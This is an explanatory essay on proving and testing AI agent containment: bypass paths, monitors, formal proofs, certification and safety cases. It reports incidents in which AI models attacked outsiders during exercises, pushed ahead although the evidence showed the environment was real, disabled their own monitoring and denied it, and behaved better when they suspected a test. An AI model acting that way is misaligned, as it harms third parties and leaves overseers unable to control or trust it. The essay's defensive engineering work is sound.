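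In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says the attack caused no real-world harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated exercises to find out how common such behaviour is. Each exercise named a permitted target, and the researchers counted how often a model tried to send malicious code to an outsider instead. They also read the models' written reasoning to see why the models held back in the other runs.

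| Model | Tried to attack an outsider | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
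| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Of the two zeros at the bottom, GPT-5.5's is less reassuring. Claude Opus 5.5 usually reasoned that an attack would be out of scope or harmful, but GPT-5.5 usually reasoned that it would not work, so an easier opportunity could change GPT-5.5's result.

Järviniemi and colleagues are not sure that the newer Claude models' low attack rates show progress. Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its behaviour was being tested in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models did so far more often, so they may have behaved well because they suspected a test. If so, the results underestimate how often these models would attack in real use.

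Recognising a simulation can also bias a result the other way, because a model that concludes that nothing around it is real may attack more freely than it would on a live system. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated (another program was generating them), so its 32% could be too high as a forecast of real behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence, partly because some models also describe real deployments as simulations.

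Testers have to observe a model's behavior, because its answers to questions don't reliably predict it. In replays of the July incident, the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With enough of this information, Claude Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run they observed. After they put an explicit instruction not to attack in the summary of its earlier work, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. At that rate, a tester who tried the instruction five times would see no attacks more than half the time.

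When an agent behaves well during a test, the control layer's gate has nothing to refuse, so its refusals go untested, as in most of Kahani and Bagherzadeh's tests of forbidden tools. Scripted calls avoid this problem because they don't depend on whether a model suspects a test. Developers still need trials with real agents, because scripts contain only the calls that somebody thought of, but they should not treat an agent's good behaviour as evidence that the gate works.

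### A simulation connected to the internet

A test can also mislead when the environment differs from its description. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems installed it.

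Anthropic blames part of the harm on the models, which tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. But it believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. In July, it had attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with the partner who built the exercises.

One simple check would very probably have exposed the problem. Before each run, a tester can try to open an ordinary connection from inside the environment to a server on the internet. The models reached outside systems in all four incidents, so such a connection evidently worked. The attempt takes seconds, while the runs in question each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. A minimal version looks like this:

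```python
def safe_to_start():
    for server in OUTSIDE_SERVERS:
        if can_connect(server):
            return False
    return True
```

Every environment will pass this check if the list of servers is empty, or if `can_connect` is broken and always returns `False`. The tester should first run the function on a machine that is certainly online, where it must return `False`. The tester should also own at least one server on the list. If that server's log shows a visit from the test environment, the connection is real, whatever is written in the instructions.

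In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was on a full replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped its attack, but when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually continued. The people running the exercise could have checked beforehand whether the internet access was real by looking at a server log.

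A successful connection proves that the environment isn't isolated, but a failed one rules out only the connection tried. Testers should try several destinations and every type of connection that the environment could offer, and repeat the check during long runs in case something changes. Checking one environment also reveals little about another unless both come from the same setup. Here they did, because the same partner had built all the exercises involved. The incidents affected four models and seven runs, and running more tests in the same faulty environment would only have repeated the problem.

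Searching for the damage afterwards was much harder than checking the connection would have been. Anthropic first searched the roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. That search left out other transcripts in which Claude also had access, and so missed an incident from January 2026. Anthropic found the incident in August, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents again, and no others as serious.

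A connection test would not have prevented AISI's July incident. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). A narrower test of whether the model could reach or change anything outside the exercise would have been useful. AISI (2026) has since said that test environments must prevent models from causing harm whether or not they behave as expected.

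Anthropic and AISI each built simulations to find out whether newer models would repeat the behaviour. In Anthropic's, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Across AISI's 100 exercises, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. These results don't contradict each other, because the two groups counted different actions in different settings. Both found that the newer models attacked less, but a developer who had read only AISI's figures might have expected almost no attacks from Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's exercise.

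Monitors' performance also depends on these differences. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. It caught the other two, so testing it only on those would have produced a perfect score.

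Test results are more likely to carry over to the deployed system if the developer tests a copy of that system instead of a specially built exercise. In a two-week project, AISI used AI models to look for misconfigurations in a staging version of its own research platform, a copy kept for trying out changes. The models found several real problems, which AISI fixed. A staging copy can still differ from the live system in its passwords, connected services and network rules, so the developer should repeat the easiest checks on the live system.

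### One build and one configuration

Even a test of the live system covers only the system as it was during the test. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its own agents weakened the monitoring meant to catch their misbehaviour. In the first, an agent running GPT Sol 6.1 disabled automatic alerts, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails*. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one of the agents later denied what it had done. The agents were working on ordinary coding tasks, and nobody yet knows why they weakened the monitoring (Zorz, 2026, *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*).

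Suppose a developer had tested similar alerts the day before an agent switched them off, and every test had passed. The result would have been correct that day but would not have shown whether the alerts still worked the next day. Rerunning the tests might not have revealed the change, because many test suites start a fresh copy of the software with its own test settings. The alerts would still be on in that copy, so the tests would pass even though the live alerts were off.

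A test report should identify what the developer tested, including the version of the control layer, its settings and policy files, the list of tools and the model. The developer can compute a hash of the files and store it where the agent cannot change it. If the live system's hash differs from the one in the report, the result does not apply to the live system, and somebody needs to rerun the tests. The comparison should use the settings that the running program has loaded, because the program may not have read the correct file on the disk.

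The report should include the model, even though it isn't part of the control layer, because the number of dangerous actions that get past a monitor depends on how often the model attempts them. In the AISI exercises, the rate of attacks on outsiders rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra, and fell from 60% for Claude Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1. If a monitor misses one dangerous action in a hundred and an agent attempts one such action in 7% of its runs, about 70 dangerous actions get past the monitor in 100,000 runs. If the developer switches to a model that attempts one in 32% of runs, about 320 get past the same monitor. Agents meet fewer temptations in real work than in AISI's exercises, so the true numbers should be much lower, but they would change in the same way.

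Small risks from updates also add up. If each update to a control layer has a 1% chance of opening a bypass path, the chance that at least one of 50 updates does so is

> 1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

If each update has a 1% chance of introducing a fault, and the developer reruns a suite that catches 80% of these faults before release, each update leaves a 0.2% risk. Over 50 updates, that adds up to about 10%. Rerunning the suite removes most of the added risk, but not the risk from faults the suite never catches.

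Different changes call for different tests:

| What changed | How an old result could become false | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway's code | A repair breaks another check | The whole suite, with mutants of the changed lines |
| A tool or connected service | The new tool never calls the gateway | One permitted and one forbidden write through every route |
| Settings or policy files | A rule disappears, or nobody receives the alerts | Tests on the live system with the settings it has loaded |
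| The agent's model | The agent tries things that the old model never tried | Attack tests and trial tasks with the new model |
| The sandbox or operating system | The isolation no longer applies | Connection and write attempts from inside the sandbox |
| The models available to attackers | Attacks that used to fail now succeed | Attack tests with the stronger model |

The last row applies even if nobody has changed the system. Claude Mythos Preview first completed AISI's 32-step exercise in April 2026, in 3 of 10 attempts. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a much better defended network in all 12 attempts. A developer who tests against attackers once a year could have passed in March and relied on that result for the rest of the year. Attack results therefore need an expiry date, which the developer should bring forward when a much more capable model appears.

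### Checks that keep running

Between formal tests, a developer can keep testing the live system with harmless forbidden actions. For the example gateway, a small program could try every hour to write to a marker file outside the workspace through the file tool, the shell tool and the scheduler. Each attempt should produce a refusal, an unchanged file and an alert, and a separate system would notify a person if any of these were missing. The scheduler would fail this check within an hour of the first run.

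The notification has to come from a separate system, because a monitor that an agent has switched off can't report that it is off. The separate system raises an alarm when an expected alert doesn't arrive. This would suit a case like OpenAI's, in which an agent disabled automatic alerts, as long as the agent cannot also change the program that checks for them.

Frequent checks limit how long a failure can go unnoticed. An agent that makes 100 requests an hour can make about 100 between hourly checks, but about 72,000 between monthly ones. The forbidden actions attempted in these checks must look like ordinary requests. If they come from a special account, or the gateway handles them differently, the checks may keep passing after the protection for real requests has failed. The checks also cover only the routes on the developer's list, and comparing that list with the deployed system is a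 separate task.

Developers can also watch for effects that should never occur, such as unexpected traffic leaving a test system. AISI's security monitoring flagged such traffic on the morning of 28 July 2026. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found malicious code it had already submitted, and stopped all related tests. The monitoring did not prevent the attack, but it let staff stop the agent that day, whereas Anthropic's January incident went undiscovered until August.

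## Can the absence of a bypass path be proved?

Developers can prove that a mathematical model of a control layer has no bypass path. The proof can't show whether the model matches the installed system, so the system may still have a bypass path that the model omits. Within the model, though, a proof is far stronger than a passing test suite because it covers every input and state, including those nobody thought to test.

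### Reasoning about every input at once

By following the loop, the developer can prove that whenever the example gateway returns `ALLOW`, every file that `write_targets` listed is inside the workspace. At the start, the gateway has checked no files, so no checked file is outside. Each pass checks one more file. If that file is outside, the gateway returns `DENY` and stops. Otherwise, all the files checked so far are still inside. The gateway returns `ALLOW` only after it has checked every file on the list.

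This argument holds for any number of files, whatever their names. It fails for the earlier mutant that checks only the first file, even though that mutant passed all six tests. The argument assumes that Python runs the code as written and that `resolve` finds each file's true location.

Formal verification means proving such claims in a language precise enough for a computer to check. Developers state the claim, called the specification, in a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. A person or an AI model then supplies the proof, and a small program inside the proof assistant checks every step.

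Many proofs are about a model of the software, so someone must also show that the software itself matches the model. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how a blockchain company first proved properties of a model of its account-balance checks, and later proved that the C++ function implementing those checks is equivalent to the model. The company began modelling the design before anyone started on the implementation, and found its first bug within a few weeks, while still modelling.

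### Remove the gate and look for a path

To prove complete mediation, the developer can draw the system as a graph, with an arrow wherever one component can act on another:

```
agent → file tool  → gateway → disk
agent → shell tool → gateway → disk
agent → scheduler  → disk
```

The developer deletes the gateway from the map, starts at the agent and follows every remaining arrow. If the search can't reach the disk, every path on the map from the agent to the disk passes through the gateway, because a path that avoided it would have survived the deletion. Here the search reaches the disk through the scheduler, so the proof fails and the developer can see which route to repair. Once the developer sends scheduled writes through the gateway, the same search no longer reaches the disk and the proof succeeds.

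The search is quick because it follows each arrow on the map only once. Suppose a request passes through 20 stages, with two alternative components at each stage. Testing every possible path would take over a million tests, but the search has only 80 arrows to follow.

If nobody listed the scheduler, the third line is missing and the search finds no path to the disk. The proof is then valid for a system without a scheduler, but the developer's system has one.

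The arrows on the map also need evidence. In the running example, the tools request a decision from the gateway and then write to the disk themselves, so a strict map would have an arrow from the file tool straight to the disk. The developer can leave that arrow out only after establishing that the tool never writes without an `ALLOW`. A safer design gives only the gateway permission to write, so the operating system blocks the tools from writing directly.

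### Sixty routes and one shared gate

*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* applies this test to agents that can take the same action through several interfaces. An agent might delete a document by clicking a button, typing a command, calling an API, running a script or using an MCP server. The paper's reference system has 12 kinds of action and these five interfaces, which makes 60 routes. Each route has five points of its own and passes through a single gate shared by all routes, for a total of 301 points and 300 arrows.

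The validator requires that each route reach its destination when the gate is present and fail to reach it when the gate is removed. Without the first requirement, a map with no connections would pass.

The 24 mutants that the validator rejected include five that leave out a route. The validator could detect those omissions because it requires a route for every combination of action and interface. It would not detect a missing scheduler, which would be a sixth interface for which it requires no routes. The 60 routes also follow a single template, so it is unsurprising that the correct map passes. The check would be more informative on the irregular map of a real installation.

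The paper's first assumption is that the map corresponds exactly to the deployed system, and killing mutants does not show that it does. The paper recommends building the map backwards from the places where effects are stored, by looking for everything that can reach them. The gateway's developer would start at the disk, ask which programs have permission to write to it, and find the scheduler. A developer reading the source code can still miss tools that register themselves while the system is running.

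The paper also advises developers to restrict shell access to a fixed set of defined operations or leave it out of the guarantee, because its method cannot predict what an arbitrary shell program will do. For many coding agents, leaving it out would exclude one of the most heavily used routes from the guarantee.

A single check at the gateway may not be enough either. Suppose the repaired scheduler gets the gateway's approval for a command at noon and runs it at midnight. By then, somebody may have replaced a folder in the workspace with a link to a system folder. The paper's design therefore checks the action again at the moment it takes effect. In the paper's own test scenarios, a shared policy without these later checks gave the right result in 1,440 of 1,732 cases. The 292 errors included all 96 cases in which something changed between approval and action. The figures show which check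 handles which problem, but not how common the problems are, because the researchers chose the scenarios.

### What Agenra proves and what it trusts

*Agenra* concentrates on the decision inside the gate. When an agent proposes a call, Python code passes it to a compiled Lean program, which checks the policy and uses up any limited permission before Python runs the tool. In the main example, an agent may send Alice the public part of a private report once. If the send fails, the agent has still used its permission.

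| Part of the process | What the Lean proofs establish | What the developers trust |
|---|---|---|
| Permission limits | The user's and the application's permissions both cover every declared effect, and no limit is exceeded | Each tool declares all its effects |
| Origin of an argument | It came from the tool that the policy requires | That tool does its job, such as removing private fields |
| Confidentiality labels | Mixing public and private data gives a private result | The original labels and the content scanners are right |
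| Approval | One approval allows at most one matching call | The reviewer judged correctly |
| Translation and execution | Nothing | Python translates the policy correctly and runs exactly the call that Lean checked |

The proofs show that the gate correctly applies its policy to the calls that reach it, but they don't rule out a bypass path, because the developers also assume complete mediation. Python keeps the agent's code away from the monitor, but the developers warn that this does not isolate arbitrary Python code running in the same process. An agent able to run such code might avoid the proved functions.

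One of these trusted parts failed in their experiments. They registered a tool that deletes several items without listing all its effects, and the monitor allowed an undeclared deletion even though the Lean code worked exactly as proved. They also made 67 altered policies, seven of which allowed something forbidden. Proofs about enforcement are as valid for those seven policies as for the original.

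A separate part of Agenra searches every sequence of calls up to a chosen length. For the report task, it examined about 12 million states in two and a half minutes and found no violation in sequences of up to eight events. It also found none when the limit was four or five events, but no sequence that short could complete the task. The developers call such a result "vacuous" because a system that can't do its job may be safe for that reason alone.

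### Where verified software has failed

Engineers have more experience with proofs of ordinary software, and most of the failures they report involve something the proofs didn't cover. The developers of the seL4 operating system kernel proved that its C code matches its specification, and for some processors they extended the proof to the compiled program. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what they assume to be correct without proof, including about 340 lines of low-level code in the ARM version, about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and the hardware. The proof that secrets don't leak also doesn't cover leaks through timing.

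One of the proof's assumptions closely resembles the scheduler problem. Some devices read and write memory directly, bypassing the processor's memory protection. Such a device could overwrite the kernel, so the proof assumes that none is present or that none misbehaves. Anyone who uses one must also verify its driver to keep the guarantee.

The developers argue that a complete list of assumptions helps because it lets reviewers concentrate on a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines. They are right, as long as the list is complete. Gunton reviews a Lean verification of parts of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that programs ran correctly. The review describes limitations that were already known, as well as gaps that people discovered only later.

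Users can also lose the guarantee by changing the software's configuration. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warns that a downloaded copy of seL4 is not necessarily verified, because the proofs cover only certain configurations. Even with a verified kernel, a system might not isolate its programs from each other if its builders design or start it incorrectly.

Tests of verified software support these warnings. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert, a compiler that turns C code into machine code, among the first major successes of large-scale verification. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues compiled randomly generated C programs with several compilers and looked for results that disagreed. They found bugs in every compiler they tested. CompCert's bugs were all in its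 unverified parts, and years of processor time revealed none in the verified parts.

The same fuzzer that found faults in the optimising stages of other compilers found none in CompCert's, which is strong evidence that proof works. But the proof had not prevented faults elsewhere in the program, so there is still reason to keep fuzzing.

A more recent experiment had a similar result. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the findings from 105 million runs of a program verified in Lean. The runs produced no memory errors in the program's own code, but they exposed two bugs outside the scope of the proofs. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. Agenra's developers list the same runtime among the parts they trust.

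Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues studied software with more connections to the outside world in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They read and tested the code of three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the layer connecting the verified code to the operating system and network, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools. They found none in the verified protocols.

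An AI control layer is more like these distributed systems than like a compiler. It receives requests from a model, passes them to tools and relies on an operating system it doesn't control. In Agenra, Python code connects these parts, and Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs in connecting code of this kind.

### Proofs in weeks instead of years

Until recently, formal verification took too much work for most developers. CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Verifying seL4 took 20 person-years.

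Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes an approach that takes much less effort. Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

The researchers turned each of the libraries' existing fuzzing harnesses into a theorem that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. An assertion is a condition the programmer expects to be true at a certain point, and the program stops if it is false. Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq checked them. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

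The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Nobody needs to read them all. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) argues that proofs are an ideal task for language models because if a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. People still need to read the theorem and its assumptions, because the checker can't verify that they are the right ones.

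OpenNET also reports that the work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had not found. Claude patched bugs during the work, and any proof that depends on a patch doesn't cover the unpatched version.

The theorems have other limits. They cover 239 entry points, so a function that no harness calls remains untested and unproved. They also assume a program with a single thread, a fixed amount of memory, and a model of Linux on RISC-V, a processor type few ordinary computers use. Proofs for more common processors are beginning to appear. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports one that covers a complete Linux program on x86, the type in most servers. Because this proof is about the machine code itself, it holds even if the compiler has bugs.

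The main limit of a proof about a control layer is that it covers only the property its theorems state. A gateway that answered `ALLOW` to every request would never crash, so a proof that it doesn't crash would be correct but almost worthless. Bypass paths are logic bugs, in which software breaks the rules for how it should work without visibly failing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

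The method could still be useful for a gate, because the theorems also rule out failed assertions. A developer could write a harness that runs the gateway on a generated call and asserts that the gateway blocks any write outside the workspace. The resulting theorem would cover every such call under the size limit. It wouldn't cover the scheduler unless the harness included the scheduler and the disk.

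### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker accepts any valid proof, even if the statement proved doesn't express what the developer meant. For example, the theorem about the gateway's loop covers the files that `write_targets` lists. If an agent runs a script and `write_targets` returns an empty list, the theorem is still true, but the script can write anywhere.

Mutants can expose such gaps in a specification. The developer changes the code and checks whether the theorem is still true. If it is, the specification doesn't rule out that fault. The result can depend on how the specification defines being inside the workspace, which is easy to overlook. It could reuse the program's own function `inside`, or it could have a separate definition, for example that the first folder in the file's full path is named exactly `work`. The table compares both versions of the specification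 with the six tests, using the eight earlier mutants that changed the program's behaviour.

| Mutant | Six tests | Proof that reuses `inside` | Proof with a separate definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the path check | caught | caught | caught |
| Remove `not` from the path check | caught | caught | caught |
| Skip `resolve` | caught | caught | caught |
| Flip `==` to `!=` in `inside` | caught | missed | caught |
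| Drop the `"/"` in `inside` | missed | missed | caught |
| Check only the first file | missed | caught | caught |
| Return `ALLOW` after a crash | missed | missed | missed |
| Delete the line that logs a refusal | missed | missed | missed |

The proof that reuses `inside` catches no more mutants than the six tests do, and it misses one that they catch. When somebody breaks `inside`, the meaning of the theorem changes too, so the gateway can allow `/etc/hosts` and still satisfy its specification, a problem that the separate definition solves.

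Neither proof catches the last two faults, because the theorem covers only the gateway's answer. The wrapper handles crashes, and the log is not part of the answer. The developer would need further theorems to cover crash handling and logging.

Both versions would also hold for a gateway that refused every call, because they forbid bad writes but don't require any good ones. Agenra's developers avoid this problem by asking separately whether any sequence of calls breaks the rules and whether any completes the task.

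Even a careful specification may leave out something users take for granted. seL4's developers warn that people may expect behaviour from the kernel that the proved properties don't capture. Users might likewise expect the gateway to stop an agent from deleting the whole workspace, but the theorem doesn't rule that out.

### The tests that remain

After a proof, the developer can stop adding tests for the cases it covers. If a loop has been proved correct for all file names, testing it on thousands more would reveal almost nothing. The developer should instead test the proof's assumptions, most of which concern the world outside the model.

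| What a proof about the gateway assumes | A test that could show it is false |
|---|---|
| The map includes every route | Attempt a forbidden write through every program that the operating system allows to write to the disk |
| `write_targets` lists every file a call will write | Run generated commands in a disposable container and compare the list with the files that changed |
| The tool performs the call that the gateway checked | Record both and look for differences, especially after unusual characters or a crash |
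| The specification expresses the intended rule | Try cases whose right answers people agreed on beforehand, including writes that should succeed |
| The installed program is the one in the proof | Compare the hashes of the program and the settings it has loaded |

The second test can be run as a fuzzing campaign with a better oracle than a crash, since any changed file missing from the list counts as a failure. Fuzzing also makes sense for the connecting code, where Fonseca and colleagues found bugs.

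These tests have the same limits as any others, so the assumptions remain less certain than the theorem. If the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the map is missing a route, the chance that the real system has a bypass path is still about 5%, even if the proof is flawless. A second proof based on the same map would not lower that chance. Finding one more program with permission to write to the disk might reveal the missing route.

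Some assumptions can also become false after the proof is finished. If a colleague connects a new tool, the proof is still valid, but only for the old map. Searching a small map takes well under a second, so it makes sense to repeat the search whenever the list of tools changes and block the release if the search reaches the disk. Somebody still has to notice the change, and in the running example nobody had told the gateway's developer about the scheduler.

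## What evidence should a containment claim require?

A containment claim should be backed by evidence for everything its wording covers, including routes, inputs, attackers and the installed version. No single method provides all of this evidence, so developers must combine several, and buyers need a way to judge the result without repeating the work. Buyers of secure products, aviation regulators and safety engineers have faced this problem for decades. They require much more than passing tests, and they have still approved products that later failed.

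### Common Criteria

The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is the main international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. The vendor writes a Security Target, which lists the product's security claims and states which parts the evaluation covers. An accredited laboratory examines the product against that document, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work. *SoK* (Patel, 2026) reviews how these evaluations go wrong, drawing partly on Patel's own work as an evaluator. According to Patel, more than thirty countries recognise Common Criteria certificates, and an evaluation usually takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

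The standard has criteria for the coverage of the tests (how many of the product's security interfaces they exercise) and their depth (how far they check the components behind those interfaces). In the older style of evaluation, the vendor writes the test plan and the laboratory measures coverage against the vendor's own description of the product. If the description omits an interface, the tests can reach full coverage without exercising it, just as the gateway's tests can cover all of its callers and miss the scheduler.

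The standard also requires the developer to give an argument, which no number of tests can replace, for why the product's security functions can protect themselves from tampering and why nothing can bypass them. Guidance from the standard's development board, CCDB (2014), gives the reason for this requirement: "without a sound architecture, the entire TOE functionality would have to be examined". The TOE, or target of evaluation, is the product being evaluated. For example, an evaluator can concentrate on the gateway if only the gateway has permission to write to the disk, but has to examine every tool if they all have that permission.

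Finally, evaluators look for vulnerabilities and grade each possible attack by adding up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. A score of 9 or less means the attack needs only a "basic" attacker, 10 to 13 means "enhanced-basic", 14 to 19 means "moderate" and 20 to 24 means "high". The table shows the scores for a hypothetical attack on a gateway, carried out first by a human expert and then by an amateur with a capable AI agent.

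| Factor | Human expert | Amateur with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time | One month: 4 | Under a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | None: 0 |
| Knowledge | Restricted design documents: 3 | The same documents: 3 |
| Access | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Ordinary computer: 0 | Ordinary computer: 0 |
| Total | 13 (enhanced-basic) | 3 (basic) |

An evaluation that considers only basic attackers could reasonably ignore this attack until the AI agent became available. The old grade would then be wrong, even though nobody had changed the gateway. The example is realistic, given that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of about 15 hours to break into AISI's hardest network.

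### What certificates have missed

Certified products have had serious flaws. Patel describes how researchers tapped the signals inside a certified device for entering card PINs, using a paperclip pushed through a hole they had made in the case. ROCA, a weakness in how some security chips generated keys, affected chips certified to resist highly capable attackers. *sec-certs* (2023), a study of public certificates, concludes that such cases call the purpose of certification into question. Its researchers had to automate the matching of known vulnerabilities to certified products because the connections were hard to trace in the public records.

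Some critics blame the incentives. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, so a laboratory that tests too thoroughly may lose customers. Patel cites Ross Anderson (not the Anderson who wrote the 1972 report on reference monitors) and Fuloria, who asked whether certification amounts to "security theatre". *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) makes a milder point, calling functional tests, vulnerability analysis and secure development practices "proxies" for security, since none measures security directly.

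The failures don't show that evaluation is useless. Patel makes no estimate of how common they are, and nobody can count the attacks that evaluators prevented by finding flaws before release. But several of the weaknesses Patel describes would also affect an evaluation of an AI control layer:

- **The boundary can exclude the difficult part.** A vendor can assign a security function to the product's surroundings, which turns it from a tested claim into an assumption. A gateway vendor could assume that "the customer connects every tool to the gateway", and the evaluation would then never look for an unguarded scheduler.
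- **Evaluators test most where testing is easiest.** Some failures, such as a broken source of random numbers, are so hard to cause from outside that evaluators test a specially modified build. The certificate doesn't show which results came from one.
- **Refusals are harder to document than successes.** If a device rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, a recording of the traffic shows only that the connection closed. A gateway's refusal might likewise come from a crash that the wrapper caught, so the test should check the reason as well as the answer.
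- **Tests examine one requirement at a time.** Nobody has to test what happens when two security functions interact.

A certificate also covers only one version in one configuration. When the vendor releases a security patch, customers must either install it and run an uncertified version, or keep the certified version with its known flaw. Developers of AI agents release updates so often that their customers would face this choice constantly.

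Evaluators learn a lot that buyers never see, because the laboratory's detailed technical report stays private and few buyers read the shorter documents that the scheme publishes. Patel complains that the certificate reduces all this knowledge to a single bit, certified or not. The statement "all tests pass" reduces the results of a test run in the same way.

### Aircraft software

Most developers of airliner software follow DO-178C, guidance published in 2011, to get regulators' approval. It sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have. Developers of Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, must meet 71 objectives, and for 30 of them someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

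Developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and trace all code and tests back to requirements. They write the tests from the requirements, not from the code, and only then measure coverage, using MC/DC at level A. If some code never ran, they have to find out why. A test or requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there. Adding a test just to run the code doesn't explain why the original tests missed it.

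This procedure would catch some bypass paths. Suppose the gateway's developer writes the requirement "every program that can write to the disk must first request permission from the gateway". To trace it, the developer has to identify the line of code in each program that makes this request. The scheduler has no such line, so the developer would find the gap before anyone runs a test, but only if the scheduler is on the list of programs.

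Investigators have blamed few, if any, fatal airliner crashes on code that departed from its requirements. The danger lies in the requirements themselves, and tests based on a specification can't show that the specification is dangerous. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor, as its specification allowed.

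Critics also object that DO-178C lists activities without explaining why they are enough. The computer scientist John Rushby has argued that the approach evidently works but that nobody is sure why, which makes it risky to drop any part of it or to assume that it will work elsewhere. It is doubtful that it would work for an AI control layer because, unlike the weather an aircraft encounters, the model that supplies the layer's inputs can look for ways around it.

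### Safety cases and the search for doubts

A safety case supplies the explanation that DO-178C leaves out. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

A case for the gateway might start from the claim that no agent on this installation can write outside the workspace. That claim depends on four others: every write passes through the gateway, the gateway decides correctly, nobody can alter it, and the installed version is the one the developer examined. The developer then lists any evidence for each. The six passing tests are evidence that the gateway decides correctly. A reviewer can easily see that the developer has listed no evidence that every write passes through the gateway.

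Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have proposed a stricter version called Assurance 2.0. They want each step of the argument to be deductive wherever possible, so that the conclusion must be true if the claims beneath it are. They also ask the case's writers to search for defeaters, which are specific reasons a step might be wrong, and to record how they dealt with each one. The case is good enough when its writers can justify believing that no credible new information would change the decision. Any remaining doubts go on a list, and somebody has to judge whether they are small enough to accept.

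One defeater for the gateway is "some program writes to the disk without the gateway's approval". To rule it out, the developer has to look up which programs have permission to write, and that search finds the scheduler. Another is "somebody has added a tool since the last review". No single search can rule that out for good, so the case has to include a procedure for repeating the search.

Safety cases can also fail badly. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had treated it as paperwork and had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A developer makes the same mistake by treating a long run of passing tests as proof that there are no faults to find.

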